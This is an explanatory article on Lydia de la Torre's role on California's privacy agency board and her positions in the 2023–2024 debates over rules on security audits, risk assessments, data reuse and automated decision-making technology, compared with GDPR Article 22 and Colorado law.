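# Lydia de la Torre on California's privacy agency and its rules for automated decisions

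## Who is Lydia de la Torre, and what was California's privacy agency asked to write?

Lydia de la Torre is a Spanish-trained privacy lawyer who sat on the founding board of the California Privacy Protection Agency from 2021 to 2024. The agency, which now also uses the name CalPrivacy, enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) and writes the regulations under it. During her term the board worked on rules for cybersecurity audits, which examine a business's security measures; risk assessments, in which a business weighs the privacy risks of using personal information against the benefits; and automated decision-making technology (ADMT), roughly software that makes or heavily shapes decisions about people. De la Torre helped draft these rules, but in March 2024 she opposed advancing the draft on risk assessments and ADMT, which went forward by three votes to two.

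### From Spanish data protection to California privacy law

Most of the public information about de la Torre's early career comes from *Spotlight on Professor Lydia de la Torre* (Mitchell, 2024), an interview in the journal of the California Lawyers Association's privacy section. She received her law degree from the Complutense University of Madrid in 1995, took a master's in taxation offered by the accounting group Arthur Andersen, and joined the group's law firm in 1996. The firm soon merged with Garrigues, then Spain's leading law firm. She moved from tax to corporate work and volunteered for anything connected to new technology.

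Spain had enacted the LORTAD, its law on the automated processing of data, in 1992, three years before the first EU directive on the subject. The law created a national data protection authority and introduced concepts that were new to Spanish lawyers, such as the "controller" of data. The firm's partners did not quite know what to do with it. De la Torre and another senior associate became the firm's lead advisers on the law. She recalls spending days trying to work out where a company should put the disclosures it required, because the privacy notice did not yet exist.

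She says Spain's constitution treats privacy and data protection as separate fundamental rights, and she does not regard the LORTAD as a privacy law. In her account, it regulated computerised processing to stop technology from eroding people's other rights, including privacy. She told Mitchell it did so by "limiting how computers are allowed to 'think' about us humans." On that reading, the law applies when a machine sorts or judges people, even if no one leaks a secret.

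She told Mitchell that she did not favour importing the EU framework wholesale. European data protection grew out of a reaction to automated processing in the 1960s and 1970s, and she connects that reaction to the use of computers by the Nazis and other authoritarian governments. Americans, in her view, had gained immensely from digital technology and agreed to leave it unrestricted until someone identified a specific concern. She thought the CCPA had found the right balance, starting from the American approach and taking inspiration from Europe. Her general view left open which European provisions California should copy, and in March 2024 she was still urging the board to match the EU's test for reusing personal data.

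De la Torre moved to the United States in 2001 for personal reasons and at first could not practise law. She worked as a court interpreter and taught interpreting until she learned that her Spanish licence qualified her to sit the California bar exam, which she passed in 2010. She then earned a master's in intellectual property at Santa Clara University and went on to work on the privacy teams at eBay and PayPal. In 2017 she returned to Santa Clara as its first privacy fellow, where she taught comparative privacy law and studied state privacy statutes. Santa Clara Magazine's *Lydia de la Torre LL.M. '14* (2019) reported that she had joined the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

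She could not keep that job while on the board, because a large firm's clients would have created conflicts of interest. She left and founded Golden Data Law, a small "teaching law firm" that serves non-profit organisations and pays recent graduates to train there. One reason, she told Mitchell, is that privacy lawyers are not fully representative of the population whose interests they protect, which makes the profession worse at finding and correcting the biases that people inadvertently build into ADMT and AI.

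### The statute and the board

The CCPA began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a businessman with a background in real estate, founded Californians for Consumer Privacy and led the campaign for the initiative from 2016. De la Torre did not support the 2017 version. She objected that its rights of access were too limited and its right for individuals to sue was too broad. She supported it after its backers amended it in 2018, before the legislature passed it. The law now lets Californians find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, opt out of its sale and limit some of its uses. It also covers employees and job applicants, which de la Torre described as unique among the states.

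Voters approved Proposition 24, also called the California Privacy Rights Act, on 3 November 2020, which amended the CCPA and created the agency. Mactaggart wrote the measure, and de la Torre sat on his group's advisory board during the campaign. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) for 12 January, Mactaggart said she was one of the first privacy experts to give him "the time of day." He said her knowledge of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, mattered because the GDPR was the campaign's "North Star."

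Proposition 24 left much of the detail to the new agency. Inside Privacy's *Members of the California Privacy Protection Agency Announced*, a law firm's summary of the agency's tasks, lists two relevant ones. The agency had to specify when businesses must perform cybersecurity audits and submit assessments to it. It also had to write rules on people's rights to learn how a business used ADMT on them (access) and to refuse its use (opt-out). These rules had to cover profiling, which is the automated analysis or prediction of things about a person.

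These instructions left much for the drafters to decide, including the definition of ADMT, which staff wrote and rewrote. Kristen Anderson, one of the agency's attorneys, told the board in March 2024 that the CCPA allowed for changes even to its own definition of profiling. One of the board's main disputes was over how far the agency could go in filling such gaps.

Five part-time members govern the agency. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the statute has the governor appoint the chair and one other member, while the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. The California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021) introduced the first five on 17 March 2021. Toni Atkins, the leader of the state Senate, chose de la Torre, who had not expected it, since she was still becoming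 a US citizen and had published no scholarly papers on California privacy law.

Two of her original colleagues, Angela Sierra and Chris Thompson, had left by the end of 2022. The board that voted in March 2024 therefore consisted of de la Torre and four others:

- Jennifer Urban, the chair, a clinical professor of law at Berkeley whom Governor Gavin Newsom appointed.
- Vinhcent Le, the speaker's appointee, who came from the Greenlining Institute, where his work as an attorney included preventing algorithmic bias.
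- Mactaggart, who had taken a seat by December 2022 and so helped to interpret a law he had written.
- Jeffrey Worthe, a member by September 2023, who had missed the agency's early work on the rules and often asked staff to explain it.

### How a draft becomes a rule

The board's votes are easy to misread without knowing the procedure behind them. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, explained that procedure at length in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) for 8 March because he thought many people outside the agency had misunderstood it.

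The early stages are informal. The agency invites written comments and holds public sessions, a board subcommittee works with staff on a draft, and the full board discusses that draft in public. The board may then vote to "advance" the text to formal rulemaking. This vote only tells staff to start preparing a statement of reasons for every provision and an economic analysis, which the state's Department of Finance has 60 days to review. The board had agreed to review the whole package again before deciding whether to open the formal stage.

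Formal rulemaking follows California's Administrative Procedure Act. It begins with a published notice and a 45-day comment period, and the agency must finish within a year. The board can add, amend or delete provisions during that time, and the agency takes further comments on modified text. Once the board adopts the rules, staff file them with the Office of Administrative Law, a state office that can reject them.

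Nobody could have adopted a rule in March 2024, so the question was whether the text was ready for staff to build on. De la Torre doubted the order of work. The agency planned a public roadshow for the spring and early summer, while staff were preparing the paperwork. She asked whether that was a good use of resources, since feedback might change the text and force staff to redo the paperwork. Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, answered that the roadshow was mainly meant to explain the rules and prepare people to comment formally. He estimated that a change that upset the economic analysis would delay the work by about four months. Laird conceded that any change before the formal stage would mean revising the statement of reasons, and de la Torre replied that the board could avoid this by settling the text first.

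Her colleagues disagreed about how much a delay would matter. Worthe thought four months was not a major problem after three years of work, while Le said the idea terrified him. Laird had hoped to open formal rulemaking in July 2024, but the board did not vote to do so until November.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Summary table of motions* gives the dates and counts of the votes below. Information about the earlier steps comes from Laird's and Soltani's accounts at the March meeting.

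| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The agency invites its first written comments, on ADMT among other subjects, and receives about 1,500 pages |
| 2022 | It holds two days of online stakeholder sessions, one of them on automated decisions |
| Spring 2023 | It asks for further comments on audits, risk assessments and ADMT |
| September 2023 | The board discusses first drafts on audits and risk assessments |
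| 8 December 2023 | The board discusses the first ADMT draft. It votes 5–0 to advance the audit rules and 5–0 to have staff revise each of the other two drafts |
| 8 March 2024 | The board votes 3–2 to advance the drafts on risk assessments and ADMT |
| 8 November 2024 | It votes 4–1 to open formal rulemaking on the combined package |
| 1 May 2025 | It votes 5–0 to publish modified text, with comments due by 2 June |
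| 24 July 2025 | It adopts the rules 5–0 and directs staff to file them with the Office of Administrative Law |

### Her part in the drafting

De la Torre worked on two sets of regulations. The first implemented the amended CCPA, and she and Urban formed the regulations subcommittee for it when the agency had very little expert staff. Urban told the board in January 2024 that de la Torre's way of dividing up the topics had been "key" to finishing such a large package. The second set covered audits, risk assessments and ADMT. For that set, she served with Le on the New Rules Subcommittee, which helped staff develop the drafts the board saw in September and December 2023.

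The statute gives the power to make rules to the board, which cannot delegate it. De la Torre told Mitchell that she had championed an active board that sets policy and holds the agency accountable for carrying it out. In her first year she pressed for regular board meetings so that members would decide policy in public, rather than staff deciding it behind closed doors. She also wanted a permanent subcommittee to direct any further changes to the regulations.

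In the same interview, given after the subcommittee released its draft on risk assessments and ADMT, she spoke warmly of the work. She expected the board and the public to change the text, but predicted "confidently" that the final rules would be a step forward. A few months later she voted against advancing those two sets of rules. The two positions are compatible, because the board was voting in March on a different text from the one her subcommittee had released. Staff had revised both drafts since December, partly to reflect what individual members told them after the meeting. Her membership of the two-person subcommittee also doesn't show which provisions were hers, or which she had accepted as a compromise with Le.

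### Her departure

De la Torre told the board on 12 January 2024, eight weeks before she voted against the ADMT rules, that she planned to step down that year. She cited personal circumstances "and the need for attention elsewhere." The Senate had already begun looking for a successor, and she hoped to avoid a gap in its representation. Brice (2024), in *Lydia de la Torre stepping down from California privacy agency board*, reported the announcement the same day. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Outgoing CPPA Board Member Discusses Rulemaking and Looming Privacy Issues* introduces her as having resigned "following her vote", which is correct if it refers to the day she left rather than to her decision to leave.

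She mentioned her departure again on 8 March, before the board reached the ADMT draft. Mactaggart had asked her to write a memo on data reuse, and she hesitated, citing her personal time and her plan to leave. So the March vote cannot have caused her decision. The board had already debated the first ADMT draft by January, and she may have been unhappy with it, but she did not connect the draft to her departure when she announced it.

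Her service ended in March 2024, according to her profiles at Santa Clara Law (*Lydia F. de la Torre*) and Squire Patton Boggs (*Lydia de la Torre*). *New member of the CPPA Board appointed*, a notice from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, says her three-year term ended that month. She returned to Squire Patton Boggs and Golden Data Law in September. Drew Liebert, a lawyer who had spent more than two decades on the legislature's staff, took over the Senate's seat in April 2024. He held it when the board opened formal rulemaking that November and adopted the rules the following July.

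## What did she want from the rules on security audits, risk assessments and the reuse of data?

De la Torre mostly tried to keep audits and risk assessments manageable for smaller businesses and to cut paperwork that did little for privacy. She also wanted businesses to ask people for consent more often before reusing their data. She argued her position on audits at the meeting on 8 December 2023 and her position on data reuse at the meeting on 8 March 2024, and she spoke about risk assessments at both.

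### Cybersecurity audits

Under the 2023 drafts, a business generally needed an audit if it had more than $25 million in annual revenue and processed enough personal information. The board had debated several thresholds in September, and by December the working threshold for personal information was 250,000 consumers. Urban wanted the audit requirement to be based on risk, which she thought depended on how many Californians' information a business handled.

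According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the December meeting, Laird presented early estimates that between 20,000 and 30,000 businesses had more than $25 million in revenue. Raising the threshold to $50 million cut the number to between 10,000 and 20,000, while doubling the thresholds for personal information made almost no difference. He expected these figures to be too high because the economists had counted businesses by revenue and by data volume separately and did not yet know how many met both conditions.

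De la Torre thought 30,000 businesses sounded low, and asked whether the figure covered every business in the world that had that much revenue and was subject to the CCPA. Soltani explained that the economists had followed a 2019 study for the state's Department of Justice and counted only businesses with headquarters or a physical presence in California. De la Torre pointed out that the official estimate would therefore leave out what the audits cost firms elsewhere. Mactaggart added that those firms would still have to comply, because the law covers anyone doing business in California. De la Torre accepted the explanation.

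She had also estimated the cost of an audit by looking at SOC audits, a common type of outside review of a company's controls, because nobody had carried out this particular kind. She put the minimum at $10,000 to $50,000 and the price for a large business at $100,000 to $150,000. At her minimum prices, auditing 20,000 to 30,000 businesses would cost $200 million to $1.5 billion. That total is rough, since Laird's count was probably too high and the draft let businesses reuse audits they had done for other purposes.

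She proposed setting the threshold by revenue and number of employees. She had found several California laws that exempted small businesses by headcount, and she wanted to leave out small and even medium-sized businesses, at least at first. None of the three colleagues who responded liked the idea. Mactaggart did not want to add a measure foreign to the CCPA. Worthe thought the amount of personal information mattered more, though he also wanted to know what the audits would cost. Urban pointed out that a company with few employees can have high revenue and hold a great deal of data, and she did not want to give businesses a reason to employ fewer people. Urban's objection is strong for a security rule, because headcount is a poor guide to how much damage a breach could do.

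De la Torre had more support on what auditors should examine. The draft said an audit could assess harms to consumers, including psychological harm. Mactaggart wanted to delete that sentence because a court had recently blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a children's online safety law, partly for making businesses express opinions about harm. De la Torre agreed and added that security professionals are not trained to judge psychological harm. (The transcript lists Laird as the speaker of these remarks, but Urban thanked de la Torre for them, and de la Torre later referred to the point as her own.) Worthe was also content to remove the sentence. Le thought the sentence was only about whether leaked data could cause such harm. The board left the decision to staff.

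Under the rules adopted in 2025, a business needs a security audit if it makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if its revenue exceeds the CCPA's inflation-adjusted threshold and in a year it processes the personal information of 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of 50,000 consumers. Neither test uses headcount. Smaller businesses got more time instead of an exemption. The first reports are due in April 2028 for businesses with more than $100 million in revenue, in April 2029 for those with $50 million to $100 million, and in April 2030 for the rest.

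### Risk assessments

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), the text before the board in March 2024, required a risk assessment before a business did any of the following:

- sold or shared personal information
- processed sensitive personal information
- used ADMT for a significant decision about someone
- profiled workers, students or applicants, or people in public places, through systematic observation
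- profiled people for behavioural advertising
- used personal information to train ADMT or AI that could make significant decisions, identify people, profile them physically or biologically, generate deepfakes or run generative models.

De la Torre presented the board with the subcommittee's December draft, which covered much the same ground, and drew attention to the trigger for training. An earlier version had applied to training any ADMT or AI, but she and Le had narrowed it to systems they considered high-risk. Worthe asked whether the list was too specific to last five or ten years. De la Torre answered that the agency could rewrite its rules in a year or two, and that the state office reviewing them might reject vaguer language.

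Staff narrowed some of the triggers further after December. Mactaggart had complained that a person looking for a restaurant on their phone in the street would count as being profiled in public. Le suggested adding the word "systematic", which the March text included.

In the risk assessment, a business had to state a specific purpose, the minimum information needed and how long it would keep that information. It also had to describe the possible harms, the safeguards against them and the benefits, including expected profit where possible. For ADMT, it had to explain the system's logic and say whether it had checked that the system worked and did not discriminate. If the risks outweighed the benefits, the business could not go ahead.

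De la Torre had prepared and reviewed such documents herself. She told the board in December that they usually ran to 40 or 80 pages, and that one of five pages would probably fail in any jurisdiction she knew. This experience explains several of her requests:

- **Reviews:** She opposed making businesses review every assessment annually. She preferred every three years, or only when the business changed what it was doing.
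- **First deadline:** Le suggested giving businesses 12 months to assess their existing activities, since they had seen the rules coming. She wanted to keep 24, because California's rules were unusually broad and, unlike other states', covered employees. Worthe and Mactaggart also preferred 24.
- **Filing:** The CCPA required businesses to submit assessments but did not say how often. She asked staff to shorten the annual filing or require it every two years, since the agency could demand the full document at any time.

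The March draft kept the 24 months and the three-year review. It also shortened the abridged assessment that businesses had to file, so that it covered only the activity, its purpose and the kinds of information involved. Businesses still had to certify compliance every year but, as Le had suggested, did not have to refile an assessment if nothing important had changed.

De la Torre was still concerned about small organisations. Unlike the audit rules, the risk assessment rules had no size threshold of their own, so a small organisation without a general counsel faced the same task as a large one. In March, Le said the duty applied to businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue and used ADMT to make decisions. De la Torre correctly pointed out that a business with less revenue could also be covered if it held enough records, and that making significant decisions was not the only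 activity that required an assessment.

The board then turned to Colorado, whose privacy law requires a similar document called a data protection assessment. Neelofer Shaikh, an agency attorney, said Colorado required one for profiling that led to important decisions, however much a human was involved. De la Torre replied that Colorado also required some form of high risk. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, Shaikh then read out Colorado's rule 9.06, which requires an assessment when profiling poses a reasonably foreseeable risk of certain harms, such as unfair or deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial or physical injury, or an offensive intrusion on someone's private affairs. The rule covers profiling even when humans review the results or take part. De la Torre asked her to read the statute as well, because she thought the high-risk requirement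 came from it.

The passage Shaikh read supports both Shaikh and de la Torre. In Colorado, human involvement does not release a business from the duty, as Shaikh said, but the duty applies only if there is a foreseeable risk of a listed harm, as de la Torre said. California's draft had no such condition and treated every activity on its list as a significant risk. The practical difference may be small for decisions about jobs or loans, where unfair treatment is usually foreseeable, but it is larger for something like behavioural advertising. De la Torre did not want Californians to have weaker rights than people in Colorado, and told Le so when he raised the possibility.

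She did support one addition to the paperwork. Le wanted the abridged assessment to list a business's safeguards, so that outsiders could see whether the business had tested its system. De la Torre said this sounded reasonable, the other members agreed, and Anderson said staff could add it.

The rules adopted in 2025 dropped that addition, and businesses do not file abridged assessments at all. From April 2028 they send the agency a yearly summary with the number of assessments, the kinds of information involved and a signed attestation, and they must produce full assessments on request. This is close to what de la Torre had asked for in December. The final rules also dropped the triggers for behavioural advertising, deepfakes and generative models, and replaced the one for public places with a narrower one for sensitive locations. Selling or sharing personal information still requires an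 assessment, which covers much online advertising. Small businesses still have no exemption beyond the CCPA's own thresholds.

### Reusing data for a new purpose

Purpose limitation is the principle that a business may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for whatever it likes. California's version is in section 7002 of the agency's existing rules, which de la Torre had helped to write. She thought the rule departed from European law for no good reason, and by March 2024 she had for about two and a half years been asking the agency to change it.

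Every rule on the reuse of data has to define when a new use is close enough to the original purpose that a business need not ask the person again. De la Torre's argument began with this question. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for deciding it, including the possible consequences for the person and the existence of safeguards. She said that Colorado had adopted essentially the same test. If the new use fails the test, the business needs fresh consent.

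Section 7002 contains both factors, harm and safeguards, but the agency had put them in subsection (d), which deals with whether the use of the data is necessary and proportionate. Subsection (b) deals with whether the purpose matches what consumers reasonably expect. De la Torre told Worthe that the placement mattered because a business that fails the purpose test must get consent, while one that fails the necessity test only risks enforcement by the agency. She considered consent "the strongest position" for the person whose data it was, and proposed moving the two factors to subsection (b). She also thought a single test for California, Colorado and Europe would make compliance easier.

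Lisa Kim, the agency's senior policy counsel, replied that section 7002 followed the structure of the CCPA, in section 1798.100(c) of the Civil Code. She said a business can rely on what consumers reasonably expect, on a new purpose that is compatible with the original context, or on consent, but its use of the data must always be necessary and proportionate. The business therefore has to consider harm and safeguards in every case, and Kim saw no reason to move those factors. She believed the California test already aligned with Colorado and the GDPR.

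A hypothetical running app shows where the two designs differ. The app records its members' routes so they can see how far they have run, and the company now wants to use the old routes to suggest running partners who live nearby. This use is close to what members signed up for, but it could show a stranger where someone lives and when they go out alone, and the company does not plan to hide the start of each route.

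Under the test de la Torre wanted, the company would weigh the close connection between the two uses against the danger and the lack of safeguards. If it found the danger too great, it would have to ask each member for permission. Under section 7002, it might decide that it did not need consent because members would expect such a feature. It would then have to consider the danger under the necessity test. If the feature failed that test, launching it would break the rule, but the company would still not have to ask members for permission.

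Kim was right that the California rule takes harm into account, but de la Torre was right that it attaches a different consequence to harm. It is less clear which design protects people better. On Kim's account, the necessity test applies even when a business has consent, so California can forbid a harmful use that people have agreed to. De la Torre's version would give people a say beforehand, without waiting for the agency to investigate. But it would depend on the company judging its own plan honestly, because a company that convinced itself its plan passed the test would never ask for consent.

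De la Torre and Kim also argued about how staff had treated her request. De la Torre said that she could fix the document in six hours if someone gave it to her, and Kim said that it would need much more discussion. Kim had first explained that the board let staff choose topics according to their resources and had not made this one a priority. She later said that she "fundamentally" disagreed with de la Torre about the law. De la Torre replied that it would have helped to hear this a year earlier, and that the agency should have been more open about its reasons. Her complaint seems fair when applied to the explanation about resources, but Kim also said that staff had discussed the disagreement with the subcommittee about two years before and had sent the board a legal memo on section 7002.

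Mactaggart wanted both sides to set out their positions in writing, and Urban suggested returning to the subject in May. De la Torre, who was about to leave the board, said she did not want the issue to delay the updates to the existing rules. The 2025 rules kept harm and safeguards in the necessity test, so a business still does not need consent for a compatible new use just because that use could hurt someone.

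## What did she object to in the draft on automated decisions, and how did it differ from European law?

De la Torre had three objections to the March 2024 draft on ADMT. She thought it could treat a simple spreadsheet formula as ADMT, and that it would produce so many notices that people would stop reading them. She also feared that letting people keep their data out of AI training would make AI systems more biased. The draft reached further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but Mactaggart, not de la Torre, made that comparison at the meeting.

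### What the draft required

The California Privacy Protection Agency's draft defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. Technology substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a key factor, such as a score that a reviewer treats as a primary reason for saying yes or no.

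A business using technology that met this definition had duties only if it used the ADMT in one of three ways, all of which also required a risk assessment. The first was making significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, insurance, school places, jobs, pay, health care or essential goods. The second was profiling people at work, in education, in public places or for behavioural advertising. The third was training ADMT for sensitive uses, a category that was narrower than in the risk assessment rules because it left out generative models.

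Suppose a large property company wanted to use software to score people applying for flats. Before scoring anyone, it had to send a pre-use notice explaining its specific purpose, the main factors behind the score and what part a human would play. Applicants could then opt out, in which case the company could not run their information through the software. If they opted out after it had started, it had to stop within 15 business days. Applicants who went ahead could ask for their score, how the company had used it and how the software's logic applied to them. If the company rejected them, it had to tell them that it had used automated decision-making technology and that they could ask for this information.

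Under the human appeal exception, the company did not have to offer the opt-out if it let applicants appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. Another exception covered security, fraud prevention and safety. Employers and schools could also refuse opt-outs from hiring, admissions, the allocation of work and pay, and the profiling of performance, if they had checked that the tool worked and did not discriminate. Anderson said an opt-out might be unworkable for an employer screening thousands of CVs for a same-day job. None of the exceptions applied to behavioural advertising or training.

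Le thought the exceptions negated many of the opt-outs, and he expected most businesses to choose human appeals. (The California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript attributes these remarks to Mactaggart, but they continue Le's argument and answer Mactaggart's.) De la Torre pointed out that human appeals were available for only some of the uses that had an opt-out.

### A text she had not approved

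When Urban said that de la Torre and Le had worked on the rules with staff for two years, de la Torre corrected her, saying that the subcommittee had not approved this text and that it was "a staff draft." She had started to say what the draft did not have from her when Le spoke over her.

The draft's basic design, a broad definition combined with a list of uses that trigger duties, predated the staff's version. She and Le had presented their subcommittee's ideas at a meeting in July 2023. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, Stephanie Wong of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, commented there on the proposed definition and the possible thresholds for access and opt-out rights. Wong thought the definition could cover any computation that furthered a human decision, including work done in a word processor or an Excel sheet. Staff later narrowed it by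 adding the word "substantially".

### The spreadsheet that grades her students

The March draft excluded calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools unless a business used them to make, replace or substantially facilitate a decision. Its example was an employer that uses spreadsheet formulas to decide whom to dismiss.

De la Torre said she used a spreadsheet to grade her students, with 70% of the result coming from their grade and 30% from participation, and asked whether the formula made it ADMT. Urban said that depended on how the tool interacted with her decision. De la Torre replied that it literally drove her choice between an A and a B. Urban answered that de la Torre's own standard drove the decision and the spreadsheet only did the maths.

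Le said the rules would not apply to her because she would not meet the thresholds. He defended the example because a company can build an entire machine-learning system in Excel and, without such a rule, could escape regulation by doing so. De la Torre thought they agreed and asked staff to make clear that they meant a complex formula.

Her grading formula seems to fit the draft's definition, since its output is the key factor in her decision. But it probably would not have triggered any duties, because the draft's list of significant education decisions covered admissions, credentials, suspensions and expulsions but did not mention course grades. Her proposed fix also had a weakness, because simple formulas can still harm people. An employer could, for example, rate staff 70% on sales and 30% on attendance and dismiss the bottom tenth.

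The text that the board sent to formal rulemaking in November 2024 made a distinction similar to hers. It treated a spreadsheet as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) if a business used it to run regressions on its best managers' data and pick junior staff who resembled them, but not if a manager used it to combine colleagues' evaluation scores. The rules adopted in 2025 exclude spreadsheets that do not replace human decision-making.

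### Notices as wallpaper

De la Torre worried that a broad definition would trigger so many pre-use notices that they would become "wallpaper" and no longer help people see which systems were risky. She compared them to the labels warning that a product may contain harmful substances, which she no longer read because they were everywhere. Mactaggart named the California law behind those labels, Proposition 65.

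None of her colleagues answered this point directly. The draft did let a business combine several notices into one and put the technical explanation behind a link. That would have reduced the clutter, but just as many systems would have needed a notice.

However, Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association told the board that nurses use such notices to organise and to bargain over new technology at work. A notice that most employees ignore can still be useful if one union representative reads it. De la Torre's objection is stronger for advertising, where people would see notices constantly and have nobody to read them on their behalf. The adopted rules require pre-use notices only for significant decisions, and exclude advertising from that category.

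### Opting out of AI training

She objected to the training opt-out because she saw "a very clear difference between thinking with data and acting with data." She did not develop the distinction further, but hiring offers an example. A company that trains a model on old job applications learns patterns from them without deciding anything about those applicants. It acts with data when it uses the model to reject someone. She also said that systems built without enough data might be biased.

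Le had supported the training trigger but told her he was "not wedded to it". He favored letting people opt out because they might not want their information in a generative AI system, as a matter of dignity, and because such systems had leaked text from their training data. He thought removing one person's data would barely change a dataset but conceded that millions of withdrawals might make a system less accurate, especially if they came mostly from one demographic group.

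That concession matters more than the total number of withdrawals. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on 10,000 past applicants, of whom 500 belong to a small immigrant community. If 300 of those 500 opt out, the company keeps 97% of its data but only 200 examples from that community, and the model may become much worse at judging its members. But keeping all 500 would not help if the company had treated them unfairly, since the model would learn from those past decisions.

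Business groups agreed with de la Torre. Robbie Abelon of the California Asian Chamber of Commerce said training was low-risk if the state regulated how companies used the finished system, and that opt-outs would hurt small businesses most because they have less data. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce also warned of worse models and more bias. But Le's example of leaked text shows that training can harm someone even if nobody uses the model to make a decision about them.

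Karla Ortiz, an artist suing over the use of her work to train AI, thought the opt-out was too weak. She asked whether she would have to opt out of hundreds of models, and do it again whenever a company updated one. De la Torre said before the vote that she had heard the artists, and that her 14-year-old daughter wanted to be an artist and was afraid of what AI would do to her career. De la Torre still voted no, citing the limits of the agency's authority.

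In her interview with Mitchell, de la Torre had praised Spain's data protection law for limiting how computers "think" about people. That sounds at odds with her leniency towards "thinking with data" in March, but the two remarks may concern different things. The Spanish law, as she described it, dealt with machines that sort and judge people, whereas training uses many people's records to build a tool, without necessarily judging any of them. She did not connect the two remarks herself, and the distinction is less convincing for a system trained specifically to recognise faces or rate workers.

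The adopted rules give people no right to opt out of training. A business must still carry out a risk assessment before using personal information to train certain systems, including those it intends to use for significant decisions.

### Workers, and critics who wanted more

De la Torre did not want to limit the draft to what Colorado required. When Le and Mactaggart debated how closely it resembled Colorado's law, she pointed out that Colorado had no equivalent rules on AI training, behavioural advertising or the profiling of workers, so it could not settle the question for those subjects. She added that workers did need protection. In July 2023 she had called some developments in employee monitoring concerning, and said California might want to require risk assessments for such monitoring even if other states did not.

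Several labour and consumer groups told the board in March that the draft protected people too little. Their main target was the phrase that Mactaggart considered far too broad, "substantially facilitate":

- **Nurses:** O'Neal said hospitals describe their algorithms as merely advisory, while nurses risk discipline for ignoring the recommendations.
- **Other workers:** Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center feared that employers would declare their own systems exempt. An algorithm could discriminate even if it was only one of several factors in a decision.
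- **Consumers:** Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said similar wording had hampered compliance with New York City's law on bias in AI hiring tools.
- **People who never find out:** Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that a company that decided its tool was not a key factor would not have to disclose it, so nobody could challenge that decision.

Tsukayama also criticised the human appeal exception. People can opt out just by stating a preference, but to appeal they must argue their case to an employee of a company that probably does not want them to succeed. Gedye described how slow an appeal could be for a prospective tenant whom a screening tool had confused with a criminal of the same name. The tenant might wait 15 days for a notice and another 45 for an explanation before having the information needed to appeal.

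Shaikh acknowledged that staff had heard both complaints about the definition. Le said he had spent three years asking industry for better wording and had rarely received any. He preferred to publish a broad draft and then narrow it, because businesses submit most of the comments and would explain where it went too far.

### Article 22 and Colorado's three levels

Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions made solely by automated means, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

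Mactaggart said the CCPA's instruction on ADMT had taken its wording from this part of the GDPR. He thought people wanted protection from machines that decide without human input, but the draft also covered a loan officer who spent a long time weighing the software's output. He called that "crazy" and said it would cover essentially all software. He accepted that a company might exploit the word "solely" by adding a token human, so he preferred Colorado's approach.

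In March, de la Torre pressed the European provision on reusing data. She did not take up Article 22 in this debate, though she was present when Wong described it to the board in July 2023. When she discussed AI training, she said only that she thought a version of the opt-out now existed under the GDPR. Article 21 of the GDPR does give people a general right to object to some uses of their personal data, but a company can sometimes override it.

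A recent ruling had also made Article 22 broader than Mactaggart's summary suggested. On 7 December 2023, the day before the board first discussed the ADMT draft, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

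The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score if it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had not performed. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected without having to opt out.

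The SCHUFA test is fairly close to California's "key factor" test, and no board member mentioned the ruling in March. But European law and California's draft still differed. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, whereas California's draft could apply even if the loan officer often disagreed with the score. Article 22 also does not cover profiling or training that leads to no significant decision.

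Colorado lets people opt out of profiling that contributes to important decisions, and its rules distinguish three levels of human involvement:

- **Solely automated:** no human reviews the processing, and the business must honour an opt-out.
- **Human reviewed:** someone looks at the result without giving it meaningful consideration. The business must still honour an opt-out.
- **Human involved:** someone meaningfully considers the data or the result and has the authority to change the outcome. The business may refuse the opt-out but must explain the profiling and the human's role.

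Mactaggart told the board that Colorado's law did not cover a business at all if people were involved in the decision. Le correctly replied that the law still required such a business to provide information. The remaining difference was that Colorado accepted a human who helped make the decision, while California's draft required one who could reconsider it afterwards.

### One loan under four sets of rules

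Mactaggart's example of a loan officer is a useful test, although many real loans would fall outside both states' rules. Shaikh reminded him that the CCPA exempts information covered by the federal credit-reporting law. The draft also excluded data covered by the federal financial-privacy law, and Colorado exempts financial institutions subject to that law. The comparison below ignores these exemptions.

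A lender buys a credit score from another company. One loan officer gives the score the most weight but also studies each applicant's income and debts, and sometimes approves people with low scores. A second officer opens each file but rejects everyone whose score is below a cut-off.

| Rules | The officer who weighs the score | The officer who follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Probably outside the rule, though "draws strongly" leaves room for argument | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
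| Colorado | The lender may refuse an opt-out but must explain the profiling | The lender must honour an opt-out |
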